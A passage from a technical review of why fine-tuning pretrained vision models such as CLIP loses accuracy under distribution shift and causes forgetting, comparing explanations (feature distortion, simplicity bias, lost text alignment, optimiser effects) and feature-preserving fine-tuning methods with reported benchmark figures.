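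The analysis explains why features move less but doesn't show that less movement means higher accuracy under shift. In the two-dimensional example, a head of 2 roughly halved the movement but left the error unchanged. Scale matters less in classification, because multiplying all the class scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest. It does change the model's confidence, so Tomihari and Sato recommend rescaling the scores after training. Their approximation treats fine-tuning as a single pass through the data with small weight changes, and they tested it only on language tasks.

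### When limiting feature change isn't enough

If distortion were the main cause of poor shifted accuracy, methods that change the features least should generally do best. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) found in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* that this holds for only some datasets. They measured feature change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same images relative to one another. CKA equals 1 for identical features, and rotating all the features together doesn't lower it. The shifted accuracies below, in per cent, are averages over each dataset's shifted sets.

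| Training data | CKA after full fine-tuning | CKA after LP-FT | Shifted, full fine-tuning | Shifted, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 0.61 | 0.92 | 45.2 | 80.1 |
| Living-17 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 71.7 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 87.5 | 81.9 |

On DomainNet and Living-17, full fine-tuning changed the features a lot and did much worse than the probe. On CIFAR-10 it changed them more than on Living-17 but did better than the probe. It was also more accurate than LP-FT by 5.1 and 7.6 points on two sets of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, even though LP-FT changed the pretrained features less. Large feature changes can evidently be useful when the pretrained features don't suit the task.

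One of the two shifted sets for CIFAR-10 was STL, where Kumar and colleagues' probe had done better than full fine-tuning. Trivedi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did better on both sets, so the result on STL seems to depend on training settings as well as on the shift. Trivedi and colleagues' CKA scores cover only in-distribution images, so they measure how much the features changed on those images but not whether the features changed by a different amount on shifted ones.

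Trivedi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning also suffers from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple cues, such as textures or backgrounds, even when more complex ones are more reliable. To measure it, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture determined the label, but the digit also matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training examples, so a model could do very well using only the digit. For the shifted test, they replaced the CIFAR-10 pictures with STL pictures, paired with either matching or random digits. They started from a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

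| Digits matching in training | Matching digits, probe | Matching digits, full fine-tuning | Random digits, probe | Random digits, full fine-tuning | Random digits, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.6 | 98.1 | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 93.9 | 99.3 | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 95.1 | 97.9 | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

Full fine-tuning did best when the digits matched but far worse than the other two methods when they didn't, so it had come to rely on the digits. A network trained from random weights relied on them even more, scoring only 10.6% to 18.2% with random digits, where guessing gives 10%. So pretraining gave some protection, and full fine-tuning removed only part of it. At the 95% level, LP-FT beat the probe, so some change to the features also helped with the pictures.

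The linear model can produce a mild version of the same failure. Suppose each input has a picture value and a digit value that are always equal in training, and the correct output is the picture value. The pretrained feature B₀ = (1, 0) is perfect, so it ignores the digit. The training inputs all lie along (1, 1), and the unseen direction is any disagreement between picture and digit. A probe finds v = 1 and continues to ignore the digit. Fine-tuning from v = 0 ends at v = 0.707 and B = (1.207, 0.207). Because the two values never differed in training, the fine-tuned model has begun to use the digit, and it predicts 0.85 times the picture value plus 0.15 times the digit value.

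When only 95% of the digits match, the training data include examples where the digit and the other cue disagree, so the direction that separates them is no longer unseen. The linear model would then learn to ignore the digit if it trained for long enough, but the real network still scored 19 points below the probe. A preference for whichever cue is easiest to learn can explain that gap, but feature distortion in Kumar and colleagues' sense can't, because their proof concerns directions that are absent from the training data.

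The domino images are artificial, and the digit is an unusually easy cue. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can lead a pretrained network to rely on a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much of CLIP's loss of accuracy on paintings or sketches comes from shortcuts in ImageNet.

### CLIP's text-derived head

The cause proposed in the theory, a random head that starts out misaligned, can't fully explain the loss of robustness, because fine-tuning also made CLIP less robust when its head was useful from the start. Wortsman and colleagues started with a head built from CLIP's sentence vectors, and full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R. Kumar and colleagues had themselves suggested starting from this text-derived head as a natural variant of LP-FT.

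This partly fits the theory, since a head can be useful without being aligned. On the same CLIP features, a head fitted to ImageNet was 8.6 points more accurate on ImageNet than the text-derived head. The text-derived head therefore left many training errors for fine-tuning to correct, and correcting them changes the features. Similarly, the starting head of 1 in the two-dimensional example gave a smaller error than a head of zero but did not predict perfectly.

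The sizes of the losses also fit the feature-distortion argument. On ImageNet-R, full fine-tuning trailed the probe by much less when it started from the text-derived head than when it started from Kumar and colleagues' random head, although the models and training recipes also differed.

It is harder to explain why a fine-tuned model can do worse than the zero-shot model under distribution shift. Theorem 3.3 bounds the fine-tuned model's distance from the correct answer but doesn't compare the model with its starting point. In the run that began with a head of 1, fine-tuning improved the prediction on the second axis from 0.71 to 0.80.

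In a simple case where training makes the linear model worse on shifted data, full fine-tuning does less damage than a linear probe, the opposite of what happened with CLIP. Let the pretrained feature be (0.6, 0.8) and the starting head 1.25, so that the model predicts 0.75 instead of 1 on the first axis and is exactly right on the second. This roughly resembles a zero-shot model that does less well on the target task than on shifted data. A linear probe raises the prediction on the second axis to 1.33, while full fine-tuning raises it only to 1.06. With one feature and positive weights, full fine-tuning always does less damage in this situation, because changing the feature supplies part of the correction and the head has to change less. On ImageNet-R, however, CLIP lost 3.7 points with the probe and 9.2 with full fine-tuning. A linear model with many features has more freedom and might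 behave differently, but Kumar and colleagues' theorems don't establish that it would.

In the linear model, training affects predictions in unseen directions only through the head, so freezing the text-derived head and training only the image encoder should leave those predictions unchanged. Testing this in CLIP could distinguish between the explanations. If CLIP still lost accuracy on paintings and sketches, the cause couldn't be a mismatch between an altered head and unaltered features. Training would have to be making the features of those images worse.

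## Forgetting, lost text alignment and other accounts

According to the feature-distortion argument, fine-tuned models misclassify shifted images because the head changes while those images' features stay mostly the same. Other possible explanations are that fine-tuning makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining, breaks the match between its image and text features, discards information about style and background, or updates the weights in steps of the wrong size. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

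### Forgetting and robustness loss are separate

A model forgets when it gets worse at its pretraining task or at other tasks it could do before. Robustness loss concerns only the target task. For example, after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP has forgotten something if it can no longer read house numbers, and it has become less robust if it misclassifies a painted lemon that it used to get right.

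Andreassen and colleagues found that replay, which mixes pretraining images into the fine-tuning data, reduced forgetting but did not preserve more effective robustness. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 until it reached 92% accuracy there. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without replay, but only to 63% with it. If forgetting caused the loss of robustness, replay should have preserved more of it.

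In a second test, they mapped CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's so that fine-tuning could start from the pretrained head instead of a random one. Effective robustness at the end of training did not change significantly, with or without replay, so the random head did not cause this loss either.

Robustness can also fall without any forgetting in the feature extractor. CLIP's linear probe left the features unchanged, but it lost nearly all of the lead on ImageNetV2 and 3.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet-R.

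The replay result comes from a small network and a mild shift, and it concerns only the lead over ordinary models. It doesn't show whether replay would prevent CLIP's outright drops in accuracy on paintings and sketches.

### Forgetting as a harm in itself

Robustness aside, a developer may want a fine-tuned model to keep its other abilities. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, call the loss of these abilities concept forgetting. They can't measure it on CLIP's pretraining data, which is private, so they sample what the model knows with other datasets. For a dataset D that played no part in fine-tuning, they compute

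Δ(D) = A(D) after fine-tuning − A(D) before fine-tuning,

where A(D) is the accuracy of a linear probe newly fitted to D. They use a new probe instead of CLIP's sentence vectors because fine-tuning can move the image features out of line with the text encoder without making the classes any harder to separate.

This measure can detect damage that the feature distortion theory doesn't predict. In the two-layer model, the features of inputs in unseen directions never change, so a new head fitted to those inputs would work as well as before. Real datasets overlap with the fine-tuning data, so the theory doesn't predict that Δ will be exactly zero. But a negative Δ means the features have become less useful, which a badly matched head can't explain.

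Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP vision transformer on ten datasets in turn. The table gives the average Δ over the other datasets, in percentage points, for the six datasets that caused the most forgetting.

| Fine-tuned on | Starting from the text-derived head | Starting from a probed head |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | −11.1 | −8.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −8.8 | −6.0 |
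| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −5.9 | −0.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −5.7 | −3.8 |
| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite scenes) | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| DTD (textures) | −3.0 | −1.8 |

Fine-tuning from the text-derived head on Cars, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet caused average losses of 1.0 to 1.6 points. Starting from the probed head reduced forgetting on all ten datasets, as one would expect if a better starting head leads to smaller changes in the features.

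Forgetting on this measure predicts robustness loss poorly. Fine-tuning on ImageNet caused some of the least forgetting, but it lowered the accuracy of Wortsman and colleagues' larger CLIP model on ImageNet-R by 9.2 points.

The effect also appears in models other than CLIP. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned several more models on ImageNet and averaged Δ over five datasets. The average loss from full fine-tuning was between 2.3 and 4.0 points in four CLIP models, 1.9 and 2.7 points in two sizes of DINOv2, and 4.3 and 5.1 points in two sizes of MAE (Masked Autoencoder). Within each family, larger models forgot less. DINOv2 and MAE learned from images alone, so lost text alignment can't be the cause of their forgetting.

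The methods that moved the features furthest from their pretrained values caused the most forgetting. Mukhoti and colleagues then started from a probed head and penalized that movement, and the average Δ became positive for eight of the ten datasets. Because they changed the amount of feature movement deliberately, this result is stronger evidence that changes to the features cause forgetting than a correlation would be.

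### The match between images and text

CLIP classifies images zero-shot by matching image vectors to sentence vectors. Fine-tuning can break this match by moving the image vectors while the sentence vectors stay in place, or by moving the two in different directions. If this is the problem, accuracy should fall when the model classifies with sentence vectors and recover when a new head is fitted to the changed features. The feature distortion account instead implies that the features of very unfamiliar images hardly move.

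In *TACO*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the match directly by swapping encoders. They fine-tuned CLIP on the video dataset Kinetics-400 and tested it on three other video datasets with unseen categories. The figures are harmonic means of the accuracies, in per cent.

| | Fine-tuned text encoder | Original text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned image encoder | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| Original image encoder | 61.4 | 60.9 |

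The fine-tuned image encoder worked just as well with the original text encoder, so fine-tuning had not broken its alignment with the text encoder. Fine-tuning improved the model on unseen categories by more than five points, perhaps because CLIP had originally learned from still images.

They also compared the whole pattern of image-text similarities before and after fine-tuning, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Across several fine-tuning methods, moderate changes were associated with better accuracy on unseen categories and large changes with worse accuracy, so a change in alignment is not always harmful. In their standard fine-tuning runs, the image features of unseen categories also changed considerably, and changed more when the text encoder was frozen than when it was trained too. The simplest version of feature distortion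 doesn't predict either result.

In a second study, *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned six image-text models on bird photographs or on ImageNet. At each checkpoint, they tested whether the model could match photographs to descriptions that omitted the class name, such as "a bird with" followed by its visible features. They selected the checkpoint that was best at matching target images to class names, as a developer might.

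On datasets with different classes from the training data, the ability to match descriptions peaked before the selected checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases. The median decline after such a peak was small, between 1.2 and 1.7 points depending on the training method. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which share ImageNet's classes and so test the kind of shift that defines robustness loss, the peak came before the selected checkpoint in only 40 of 72 cases.

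Onda and colleagues examined one bird model more closely. Between the peak and the selected checkpoint, photographs of held-out species became more similar to both the correct description and a competing wrong one, but their similarity to the wrong one increased more. The image features alone still separated the species well. This fits the alignment account, since the visual information was still there but matching it to the text vectors had become less reliable. However, this was a single run, and a control model with a frozen text encoder didn't show the same clear pattern.

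Lost text alignment explains forgetting in zero-shot use better than it explains robustness loss. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues' model classified images with a head trained along with the features. The original sentence vectors only initialized that head. Full fine-tuning was also less accurate than linear probing under distribution shift in models pretrained with MoCo-v2, which has no text encoder.

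### Loss of context

A narrower account is that fine-tuning removes information about an image's context (its style, background or medium). A model can predict the label "dog" without representing whether the dog is painted or photographed, so training may weaken the features that represent context. CLIP could then no longer take an unusual style into account when it classifies the object. This account predicts that accuracy falls most on images in unusual styles, whereas the feature distortion account does not single out style.

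*Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) tests this with PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each of these four contexts, the researchers wrote sentences combining the context with each class name and averaged the sentences' vectors. They used the four averages to classify images by context. Zero-shot CLIP identified the context of 82.5% of the images. After fine-tuning on class labels, it identified 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

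The test relies on sentence vectors, so the large drop could mean either that the image features lost the context or that they still contain it but no longer match the text. A linear probe trained to recognise the four contexts from the fine-tuned features would show which is true.

The result also doesn't show that losing context lowers accuracy under distribution shift. Ignoring style could even help a classifier, since a dog has the same label in a photo and a sketch. CLIP's linear probe lost accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch although its features still held all the original context, so loss of context can't explain the whole effect.

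### Attention drift and representation drift

Two studies from 2026 look for changes inside CLIP that go along with forgetting. Both concern vision transformers, in which a summary vector collects information from the patches of an image. It gives patch j a weight aⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The entropy of these weights,

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ,

is high when attention covers many patches and low when it concentrates on a few. Attention drift is the percentage change in H from the pretrained model.

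*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Earlier comparisons had often used different learning rates for the two methods, which made it hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate. Xia trained one small CLIP model with both methods at the same four learning rates, with five random seeds per setting, on EuroSAT and on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. Xia then tested the model from each of the 80 runs zero-shot on CIFAR-100.

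Before fine-tuning, the model scored 60.2% on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the four learning rates, full fine-tuning lowered this score to 11.3% after training on EuroSAT and 8.5% after Pets, while LoRA lowered it to 45.1% and 58.0%. Some LoRA runs forgot little because they hadn't learned much of the new task; at the lowest learning rate, LoRA reached only 19.1% on Pets. But LoRA also forgot less when both methods had learned the task. Its best setting reached 91.9% on Pets and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while the best full fine-tuning setting reached 91.2% on Pets and kept 5.0% on CIFAR-100.

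Models whose attention stayed broader tended to forget less. The correlation between attention entropy and CIFAR-100 accuracy was 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on Pets. Xia uses attention to describe the change and doesn't claim that it causes the forgetting. The two methods train different sets of weights, so the same learning rate may change the model by different amounts.

A broader comparison weakens the case for attention. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) compared several measures of internal change with retention, the percentage of its original CIFAR-100 zero-shot accuracy that the model kept. Xia used 48 runs, again with EuroSAT, Pets, full fine-tuning and LoRA, and checked the conclusions on another 48 runs with textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB). One measure, CKA, needed only a few hundred unlabelled images from the target task. The table gives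 rank correlations with retention.

| Change from the pretrained model | EuroSAT and Pets | DTD and GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| CKA similarity of features | +0.96 | +0.95 |
| Movement of output features | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Relative size of weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| Change in attention entropy | +0.36 | +0.31 |

CKA after the first of six epochs predicted final retention just as well on EuroSAT and Pets, with a correlation of 0.96. Attention entropy was a poor predictor because whether it rose or fell depended on the task. Attention usually spread out on satellite images and textures, where the evidence covers the whole image, and concentrated on pets and traffic signs.

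Two comparisons suggest that neither attention drift nor the total weight change determines how much a model forgets. On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning and LoRA raised attention entropy by almost the same amount (0.99% and 0.98%), but full fine-tuning retained 41.2% of the original CIFAR-100 accuracy while LoRA retained 86.4%. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than one of the full fine-tuning settings did, yet it retained 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for that setting. Forgetting evidently depends on which layers change as well as how much they change.

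Representation drift is a more plausible part of the cause, since zero-shot predictions depend on the image features once the sentence vectors are fixed. But the correlation of 0.96 doesn't prove it, because learning rate affects both measures. Raising it increased internal change and, in the EuroSAT runs with full fine-tuning, cut retention from 55.0% to 3.7%. Moving the weights halfway back towards the pretrained model restored much of the lost accuracy, but this changed both the features and the attention. Mukhoti and colleagues' penalty acted directly on the features, so it comes closer to a causal test.

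Both of Xia's studies measure forgetting on other tasks, not accuracy on the target task under distribution shift. Large changes to the features can even improve that accuracy, as they did in Trivedi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models.

The results also help to separate lost information from lost text alignment. In the EuroSAT runs that retained 41.2%, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 36 points, from 61.3% to about 25%. With newly fitted probes, Mukhoti and colleagues found an average loss of 5.7 points after fine-tuning a CLIP model of the same size on EuroSAT. Their average covers other datasets too and the training recipes differ, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the zero-shot loss is a mismatch between image features and text that a new head can repair. The mismatch is probably more than a rotation of all the image features, because a rotation alone would have left CKA at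 1.

### The optimiser

Another explanation involves the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every weight, so weights with large gradients move furthest. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been, so the weights move by more similar amounts.

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) measured the gradients in seven pretrained models at the start of fine-tuning. In vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the first layer had much larger gradients than the rest. With SGD, a learning rate high enough to train the other layers therefore changes the first layer too much.

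This account predicts that freezing the first layer should help SGD but make little difference to AdamW. In a base-size vision transformer, that layer holds only about 0.7% of the weights, and the feature-distortion argument gives no reason to expect it to matter so much. The table gives average accuracy under distribution shift, in per cent, over five datasets that include satellite images, tumour slides and DomainNet.

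| Model | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CLIP, large | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Average of all seven models | 72.0 | 76.0 | 76.7 |

As predicted, freezing the first layer raised SGD's average out-of-distribution accuracy by almost five points but AdamW's by only half a point, to 76.5%. In-distribution accuracy differed much less between the optimizers, at 90.3% for SGD and 91.5% for AdamW, so a developer checking only that could easily miss the problem.

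The large gradients seem to come from a mismatch between the optimisers used in pretraining and fine-tuning. Kumar, Shen and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet design with AdamW and with SGD. Only the AdamW version had unusually large first-layer gradients, and it did worse under shift when they fine-tuned it with SGD. The choice of fine-tuning optimiser made little difference for Google's BiT networks, which had been pretrained with SGD.

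On Living-17, however, SGD usually beat AdamW in models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, perhaps because Living-17's images closely resemble the pretraining data. AdamW's largest out-of-distribution gain over SGD was 33 points, on DomainNet with the large CLIP model. AdamW also gained nearly 13 points in-distribution there, so SGD had failed to learn the target task properly as well.

Badly sized steps may therefore cause some of the robustness loss reported for models fine-tuned with SGD. They can't explain damage from fine-tuning in general, since Xia's second study used AdamW throughout and still found severe forgetting.

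### Comparing the accounts

No account explains all the results, and each has at least one result that it can't explain alone.

| Account | What it explains best | What it can't explain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distortion | Full fine-tuning doing worse under shift than a probe on good features | Worse accuracy on other datasets even with a newly fitted head |
| Forgetting | Features becoming less useful for other tasks | The linear probe's loss of robustness with intact features |
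| Lost text alignment | Large falls in zero-shot accuracy on other tasks | Losses in models without a text encoder |
| Loss of context | Larger losses on renditions than on ImageNetV2 | The probe's losses on renditions and sketches |
| Badly sized steps | The gap between SGD and AdamW in newer models | Severe forgetting under AdamW |

Feature distortion and lost text alignment are the hardest two accounts to tell apart, because in both the image features no longer suit the vectors that classify them. To separate them, one could fine-tune two copies of CLIP on ImageNet, both starting from the text-derived head but with the head frozen in one copy, and test them on the renditions in ImageNet-R. If feature distortion causes the drop in accuracy, freezing the head should prevent most of it. If instead the features of renditions drift away from the text vectors, the copy with the frozen head should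 lose accuracy too.

Fitting new heads to half of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images and testing them on the other half would show whether the fine-tuned features still contain the information needed to classify these images. If a new head is as accurate on the fine-tuned features as on the pretrained ones, the drop in accuracy comes from a mismatch between the features and the fine-tuned model's head. If it is less accurate, fine-tuning has damaged the features.

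## Training methods that preserve pretrained features

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, but nothing in its loss keeps the model close to them. Several methods preserve more of the pretrained model during training. Some start with a better head, some keep the pretraining loss, some penalise changes to the weights or features, and some freeze most of the network.

### A better starting head

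LP-FT fits a linear probe first and then trains all the weights, starting from the probe's head. The features move less because that head leaves smaller errors to correct. Kumar and colleagues tested LP-FT on the same six datasets and ten shifts as before. Its accuracy averaged 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% under shift, compared with 85.1% and 59.3% for full fine-tuning and 82.9% and 66.2% for the linear probe.

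Extra tuning doesn't explain LP-FT's 9.6-point gain over full fine-tuning under shift, because both methods chose from the same number of learning rates, again without using shifted data. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues also halved the length of each LP-FT stage to match the compute of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had reached only 61.3% even when tuned on the shifted data.

LP-FT's lead over the linear probe is less consistent across datasets. It was 10.8 points ahead on CIFAR-10.1 and 5.6 on STL, and the reported averages imply a lead of about 2.5 points on the four shifted ImageNet sets. The two methods were within about a point of each other under shift on Living-17, Entity-30, DomainNet and FMoW.

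On FMoW's in-distribution satellite images of North America, LP-FT scored 51.8%, compared with 49.1% for linear probing and 56.5% for full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features may not have suited satellite images. If so, a method that changes those features only slightly also preserves their weaknesses.

CLIP already has a usable head, made of sentence vectors, so a probe may add little. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) compared three starting heads on a small CLIP vision transformer, ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet and, separately, on DomainNet's photographs. For ImageNet, the shifted averages below cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. For DomainNet, they cover paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

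| Model | ImageNet | Shifted ImageNet sets | DomainNet photographs | Other DomainNet styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 59.3 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Linear probe | 78.6 | 54.4 | 86.0 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuned from a head of zeros | 83.1 | 55.6 | 87.7 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuned from the probe (LP-FT) | 82.1 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuned from sentence vectors | 82.8 | 57.1 | 88.5 | 54.7 |

LP-FT had the lowest accuracy of the three under distribution shift, below even starting from zeros. The linear probe had already lost much of CLIP's accuracy under shift before fine-tuning began. On DomainNet, the probe was nearly 11 points less accurate than the zero-shot model, and fine-tuning from it didn't recover the loss.

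These results conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, who used a CLIP transformer of the same design and found that LP-FT did much better than full fine-tuning from a random head. The probes may explain part of the difference, since Kumar and colleagues' probe averaged 58.1% on the four shifted ImageNet sets, almost four points more than Nam and colleagues'. Nam and colleagues also used one learning rate for all three heads, although LP-FT usually needs a lower one. The benefit of LP-FT for CLIP therefore seems to depend on how accurate the probe is under shift, and the sentence vectors are a safer starting point when the probe does badly.

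### The pretraining objective

Standard fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with a classification loss and doesn't train the text encoder. In *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), Goyal and colleagues instead keep the contrastive loss and train both encoders, a method they call FLYP. Each label becomes a sentence, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the encoders train on batches of images paired with their class sentences. At test time, the model classifies images as zero-shot CLIP does, but with sentence vectors from the fine-tuned text encoder.

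FLYP's contrastive loss is imperfectly suited to class labels. Nearly every caption in a pretraining batch is different, but in fine-tuning, images of the same class have the same caption. In a batch of 512 images drawn evenly from 1,000 classes, about 131 pairs share a class, and the loss counts matching either image to the other's caption as a mistake. Goyal and colleagues still found that FLYP outperformed methods designed specifically for fine-tuning, and they describe the reason as an open question.

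FLYP's advantage over full fine-tuning depends on how accurate the fine-tuning baseline is. Two later papers report almost the same average accuracy for FLYP on the four shifted ImageNet sets, 60.6% and 60.7%, but full fine-tuning is more than five points lower in one paper and 1.5 points lower in the other. In both papers, FLYP is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so keeping the pretraining loss isn't enough to keep the pretrained model's accuracy.

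### Penalties on weights, features and text scores

A more direct approach adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · penalty,

where λ sets the strength. Write θ for the model's weights, g(x) for the vector of image x and h(t) for the vector of text t, with a subscript 0 for the pretrained model. The main penalties are:

| Method | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Distance from the pretrained weights (L2-SP) | ½‖θ − θ₀‖² |
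| Distance from the pretrained features | ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖² |
| Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (CAR-FT) | −Σₘ p₀(m given x) log p(m given x) |
| Lipsum-FT | (1/2M) Σₘ [h(tₘ) · g(x) − h(tₘ) · g₀(x)]² |

The weight penalty applies equally to every weight, although the same change in two different weights can affect the features very differently. Nam and colleagues tried four penalty strengths on ImageNet. With the one they selected, average accuracy under distribution shift was 57.3%, only 0.2 points higher than in their full fine-tuning run.

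The feature penalty acts directly on the features. Mukhoti and colleagues used a version of it to prevent forgetting. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applied a simpler version to only the image encoder's final output.

CAR-FT protects only information about an image's context, such as whether it is a painting or a sketch. It uses sentence vectors that describe contexts to compute the probability that an image belongs to each one. It then adds a penalty that is smallest when the fine-tuned model gives the same probabilities as the pretrained one.

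Lipsum-FT uses random text instead of chosen contexts. At each training step, it draws M = 80 strings of eight random tokens (words or pieces of words) from CLIP's vocabulary and penalizes changes in each string's similarity to the image. Because the text encoder h stays frozen, the penalty equals (1/2M) Σₘ [h(tₘ) · (g(x) − g₀(x))]², where g is the image encoder being fine-tuned and g₀ is its pretrained version. The penalty discourages changes in how similar the image features are to the text vectors, but it lets the features move freely at right angles to all of those vectors.

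In Nam and colleagues' runs, CAR-FT averaged 59.4% accuracy on the four shifted sets and Lipsum-FT averaged 62.7%. Lipsum-FT uses random text instead of descriptions of context, and squared differences instead of probabilities. On ImageNet-A, CAR-FT scored 43.7%. Using squared differences alone raised accuracy to 49.2%, using random text alone raised it to 48.4%, and using both raised it to 49.9%. Random text worked at least as well as descriptions of context, which makes it less likely that a model needs to keep context in particular.

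### Training fewer weights

Another way to limit change is to train only part of the network. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W_new = W + BA.

For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together hold 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in W. Surgical fine-tuning trains some of the original layers and freezes the rest. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* argues that tuning selected parts, such as embedding layers or prefixes (trainable vectors added to the input), can preserve pretrained information and improve accuracy under shift.

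The evidence for this group mostly concerns forgetting. Xia's experiments, described earlier, found that LoRA and training only the last block both kept far more of CLIP's accuracy on another dataset than full fine-tuning did. But training few weights doesn't guarantee small feature changes, since a large enough LoRA update BA can move the features a long way. It can also limit what the model learns. Nam and colleagues note that the best prompt-learning method they cite, which trains only the input text's vectors, reached 73.6% on ImageNet, compared with 82.8% for their full fine-tuning.

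### Difference Vector Equalization

Difference Vector Equalization (DiVE) builds on FLYP but allows the features to move only if they all move together (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025, *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*). Adding the same vector m to two points leaves the difference between them unchanged, because (a + m) − (b + m) = a − b. If fine-tuning shifted every image and text vector by the same m, it would preserve the pattern of distances that CLIP learned.

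DiVE measures the shifts on a reference set of about three million captioned web images, CC3M, alongside the target data. For a reference image x and its caption t, the difference vectors are

u = g(x) − g₀(x) and v = h(t) − h₀(t).

A running average m tracks the typical shift. After each batch, m becomes 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the mean of all the u and v in the batch. The penalty has two parts, each averaged over the batch:

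(‖u − m‖² + ‖v − m‖²) + ‖u − v‖².

The first part of the penalty pulls every shift towards the average shift, and the second makes an image and its caption shift alike. Suzuki and colleagues multiply the penalty by 1,000 and add it to FLYP's loss. On the five usual distribution-shift test sets, FLYP alone averaged 59.5% accuracy. Adding only the first part raised this to 62.9%, adding only the second raised it to 62.6%, and adding both raised it to 63.2%.

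They argue that DiVE works better than a penalty that holds the vectors still because it leaves the model more room to adapt. They compare it with SnD, a continual learning method that penalises any movement of the reference images' vectors, which averaged 60.7%. But they report that the difference vectors had an average length of only 0.0001 to 0.001, in a space where every image and text vector has length 1. A shared shift that small can hardly change which class the model predicts, so other differences between the methods probably matter more, such as DiVE's much stronger penalty and its added constraint on the text vectors.

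The reference data also contribute to the gain. DiVE averaged 60.6% when CC3M was replaced with the 8,000 images of Flickr8K, and 62.3% when it was replaced with the 118,000 images of COCO Captions. DiVE used 2.7 times as much memory as FLYP and took 64% longer per epoch.

### Fine-tuning through a sparse autoencoder

Morelli and colleagues' method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The method needs no captions or reference images. For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 directions, and each image uses 16 of them. Many directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint".

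The autoencoder trains once on the pretrained model's features and then stays fixed. During fine-tuning, let Δr be the change in an image's feature vector and Δs the change in its dictionary activations, the amounts of each direction it uses. The penalty is

λ₁‖Δr − DΔs‖² + λ₂ · (1/2048) Σₖ (1 − mₖ)|sₖ|,

where D is the matrix of dictionary directions and sₖ is the fine-tuned activation of direction k. The number mₖ is 1 if the pretrained model already used that direction for the image and 0 if not. The first term is large when the features change in ways that the dictionary can't express. The second charges the model for using new directions. Since each image always uses 16, the cheapest way to learn is to change the amounts of the directions already in use.

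In one example, zero-shot CLIP mistakes a pirate ship for a schooner. Its strongest direction for the image is associated with schooners, and a weaker one is associated with pirate ships. SAE-FT makes the pirate ship direction stronger than the schooner direction without removing either.

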